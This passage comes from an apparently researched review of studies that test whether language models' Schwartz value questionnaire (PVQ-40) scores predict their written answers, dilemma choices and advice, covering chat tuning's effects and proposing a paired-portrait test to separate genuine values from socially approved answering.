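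Seven models showed a similar split when they were assigned identities, such as an older or a left-wing person. Their PVQ-40 scores generally moved in the same direction as real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the probabilities of written answers, the average similarity was −0.03. The models had evidently learned how different people fill in questionnaires, but this had little effect on which answers they were likely to write.

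The probability measure has weaknesses that could hide a real disposition. It sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, so longer answers score lower. If every token had a probability of one half, a 40-token answer would score −28 and an 80-token answer −55. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis per token, and the gap between the questionnaires and the written answers remained. But the measure also compares values across different sets of situations without correcting for how predictable the answers in each situation are, so a value could rank low because its answers belong to unusual situations.

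The links between answers and values are also noisy, although they carry some information. People's ratings of the answers grouped by value as expected, but the models' probabilities did not. Because ratings and probabilities are different measures, this comparison cannot show that people would do better on the same task.

Chetvergov and colleagues gave each model thousands of everyday, moral and AI-related situations and asked for a short free-text answer about what to do and why. A separate language model then scored which values each answer supported. Across 14 configurations, the median rank correlation between the PVQ-40 scores and the scores for these answers was 0.04, and individual correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46.

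| Value | Rank in free answers | Places moved from PVQ-40 rank | Answers in which the scorer found the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | Up 2 | 16% |
| Security | 2 | Up 3 | 17% |
| Conformity | 3 | Up 6 | 17% |
| Achievement | 4 | Up 3 | 21% |
| Self-direction | 5 | Down 4 | 28% |
| Stimulation | 6 | None | 10% |
| Tradition | 7 | Up 1 | 8% |
| Hedonism | 8 | Down 4 | 7% |
| Universalism | 9 | Down 7 | 5% |
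| Power | 10 | None | 7% |

The free-answer ranks average over 34 configurations, so the panels differ. The two rankings in the table still partly agree, even though their correlation is near zero. Power is last in both, and benevolence is in the top three of both. Conformity and universalism account for about three fifths of the disagreement, measured by squared differences in rank.

Universalism probably ranks low because the situations rarely bring it up, which may also explain its low rank in *Value Portrait*. The scorer found universalism in only 5% of answers, but nearly all of those answers supported it.

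The results also depend on the scorer. The main scorer found no value in 47% of the answers. Another, which detects whether a value is present but not whether the answer supports it, ranked universalism first, power ninth and achievement last. A scorer based on FULCRA agreed most closely with human labels on a sample of 200 answers. It ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest, which is closer to the questionnaire profile than the main scorer's ranking.

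Chetvergov and colleagues say the near-zero correlation is to be expected, because the portraits and the situations differ in subject and format. When models rated ready-made responses to the same situations, the resulting profile had a median correlation of 0.44 with the one from their free answers. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the subject matter, though using one scorer for both could have inflated the 0.44. The near-zero correlation is good evidence against using the PVQ-40 to predict which values a model will mention in its advice, but weaker evidence that the questionnaire answers are merely socially approved ones.

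In the same experiment, when models had to choose between their own earlier answer and the ready-made responses, all 17 configurations with enough data favoured their own. The median score was 0.79, where 1 means always choosing their own answer. This preference is stable, but it could just as easily be for a familiar style of writing as for the values expressed.

### Choices in dilemmas

The main evidence that the profile guides behaviour comes from two studies of medical dilemmas. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave each of their four models from 2023 two dilemmas from mental health care, ten times each, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. The models chose universalism or self-direction all 80 times, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the profile predicts the models' answers.

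The result adds little to the case for values over approved answers. Evidence favours one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rival. Here

$$\frac{P(\text{80 of 80}\mid\text{values})}{P(\text{80 of 80}\mid\text{approved answers})}\approx 1$$

because a model looking for the approved option would also choose equality over power and, in a modern clinical setting, a patient's autonomy over tradition. The 80 answers are also repeated runs of four models on two questions, not 80 independent tests. And since every model chose the same way, the study could not test whether differences in their scores predicted differences in their choices.

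Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' later study of primary care comes closer to testing whether the scores reflect values, because GPT-3.5 had an unusual profile. It scored above the human median on power and tradition and below it on self-direction, the reverse of the other three models. The researchers gave each model four cases, ten times each, and asked which option was better for primary care.

| Case | Values in conflict | GPT-3.5 | The other three models |
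|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccines | Universalism or power | Power in 9 of 10 | Universalism in 29 of 30 |
| Experimental therapy overseas | Universalism or power | Universalism in at least 8 of 10 | Universalism in at least 28 of 30 |
| Dialysis at the end of life | Self-direction or tradition | Self-direction in all 10 | Self-direction in all 30 |
| Contraception | Self-direction or tradition | Self-direction in all 10 | Self-direction in all 30 |

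The flu case is the best evidence in either study, since GPT-3.5, the model with the unusual power score, also made the unusual choice. But if one of the four models was going to stand out, there was a one in four chance it would be GPT-3.5. Its choices also didn't follow its profile in the other three cases. With only four models, a correlation between scores and choices would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. GPT-3.5 may also have been worse than the others at spotting the approved answer, both on the questionnaire and in the flu case.

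Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also found that the more strongly a model recommended one option, the less strongly it recommended the other. This shows that the models treated the options as alternatives, which they would do whether their scores reflected values or socially approved answering.

Larger studies find a weaker link. *Knowing But Not Doing* turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option served a different value. The correlation between PVQ-40 scores and choices averaged 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 Americans. With ten values, a single correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the difference between models and people means little. The link is weak in people too, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that only the models' answers are insincere.

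The choices may reflect the options more than the respondents. Every pair of models chose values in almost identical proportions, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the average person's choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. In one example, a separated parent is upset that their child will meet the other parent's new partner. The options include insisting on a say in all such plans and suggesting a talk about their earlier agreement. Most people would recommend the talk however much they care about power in general.

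*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also reports substantial gaps between six models' stated values and the actions they select. The size of the gap depends on the value, the country and the topic. In one case about health in Nigeria, a model gave an answer disagreeing with social power as a value and then selected the action that expressed it. Kovač and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between value scores and donation choices.

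### Before and after chat tuning

If the profile came entirely from human text, base models should already have it. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their chat-tuned versions. On the original PVQ-40, the value labels explained 42% of the variation in the base models' ratings, well above the 23% expected by chance. After tuning, they explained 61%. With the reworded portraits, they explained 45% both before and after tuning.

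Base models therefore already distinguish between values, and tuning sharpens the distinction mainly when the value is easy to recognise. Song and colleagues found this pattern in all four pairs, with a p-value of .0625, the lowest a one-sided test can give with four pairs. Tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for concern for others and similar traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. Scores for the same traits based on the probabilities of written answers rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, about what chance would give.

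Tuning had even less effect on the models' free answers in Chetvergov and colleagues' study. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, it changed the typical score for each value by less than 0.03, while the highest and lowest values were 0.15 apart. Benevolence rose in only four pairs. The scorer may have missed subtle changes, but these results do not support the idea that chat tuning makes a model's written advice much more caring. They fit better with the idea that the ranking is already in human text and tuning makes it more pronounced on questionnaires.

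Chat tuning has several stages, and *Value Drifts* (2025) traces the effect of each on models' opinions about topics such as abortion. Training models to imitate example conversations set their opinions. The next stage, which rewards the replies that raters prefer, changed those opinions very little across three training methods and two popular datasets. If Schwartz scores behave the same way, example replies would influence them more than raters' approval does. But the study measured positions on particular issues, and other preference data might have larger effects.

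### Subjects that don't fit an AI

The poor fit between human test items and language models clearly affects some answers. In Segerer's study, DeepSeek R1's stated reason for a low rating was its lack of personal ambition. Meyer and colleagues note that many human test items assume the respondent has a body or a will.

This explanation fits only some of the values. Models have no families, which may help explain why they rate tradition low, but they also have no close friends and still rate benevolence high. They cannot enjoy food or leisure, yet hedonism ranked fourth among the open models on the PVQ-40. The explanation also fits power less well, because only one of the three power portraits is about wealth, and a model can give orders and make decisions in conversation.

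Advice to people is another test of the poor-fit explanation, because people do have careers, pleasures and families. Achievement rises from seventh to fourth in the free answers, as that explanation predicts, although three of the four alternative scorers put it among the lowest two. Hedonism falls, and power stays last. Poor fit may therefore lower achievement and tradition on the questionnaires, but it does not explain why power ranks last.

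### A test that would separate the explanations

The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* gave nearly the same PVQ-40 profile in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.95. This stability does not show whether the scores reflect values, because socially approved answering could produce it just as easily.

A better test would adapt Okada and colleagues' paired format to Schwartz's values. Researchers would write new portraits for all ten values, have people rate how socially desirable each portrait is, and pair equally desirable portraits of different values. For example, a power portrait of someone who takes charge when a group cannot decide might be as acceptable as a benevolence portrait of someone who remembers friends' birthdays. Researchers would also need to check that the new power portraits still appeal most to people with high power scores, because making the portraits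 more acceptable could stop them from measuring power.

If benevolence still ranked above power in these pairs, social approval could not easily explain the ranking. If the ranking disappeared in the pairs but returned on an ordinary rating scale, socially approved answering would be the more likely cause. Giving the pairs to base models and their tuned versions would help separate the effects of human text from those of assistant training. To test for poor fit, researchers could ask models which portrait describes a good life for a user.

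The test would also need choices in realistic tasks where both options are about equally acceptable and nothing in the prompt names a value. Researchers would then check whether models with higher power scores choose the power option more often. They would need about 47 models with different profiles, not counting several sizes of the same model as independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between scores and choices.

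A simpler check uses the public raw results from *Knowing But Not Doing*. Two of its PVQ-40 prompts tell the model that the test measures Schwartz's basic values, and two others do not. Comparing them would show whether naming the test raises universalism scores and lowers power scores. If it does, at least part of the profile depends on whether the prompt states the test's purpose. A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because the portraits may already reveal that purpose.
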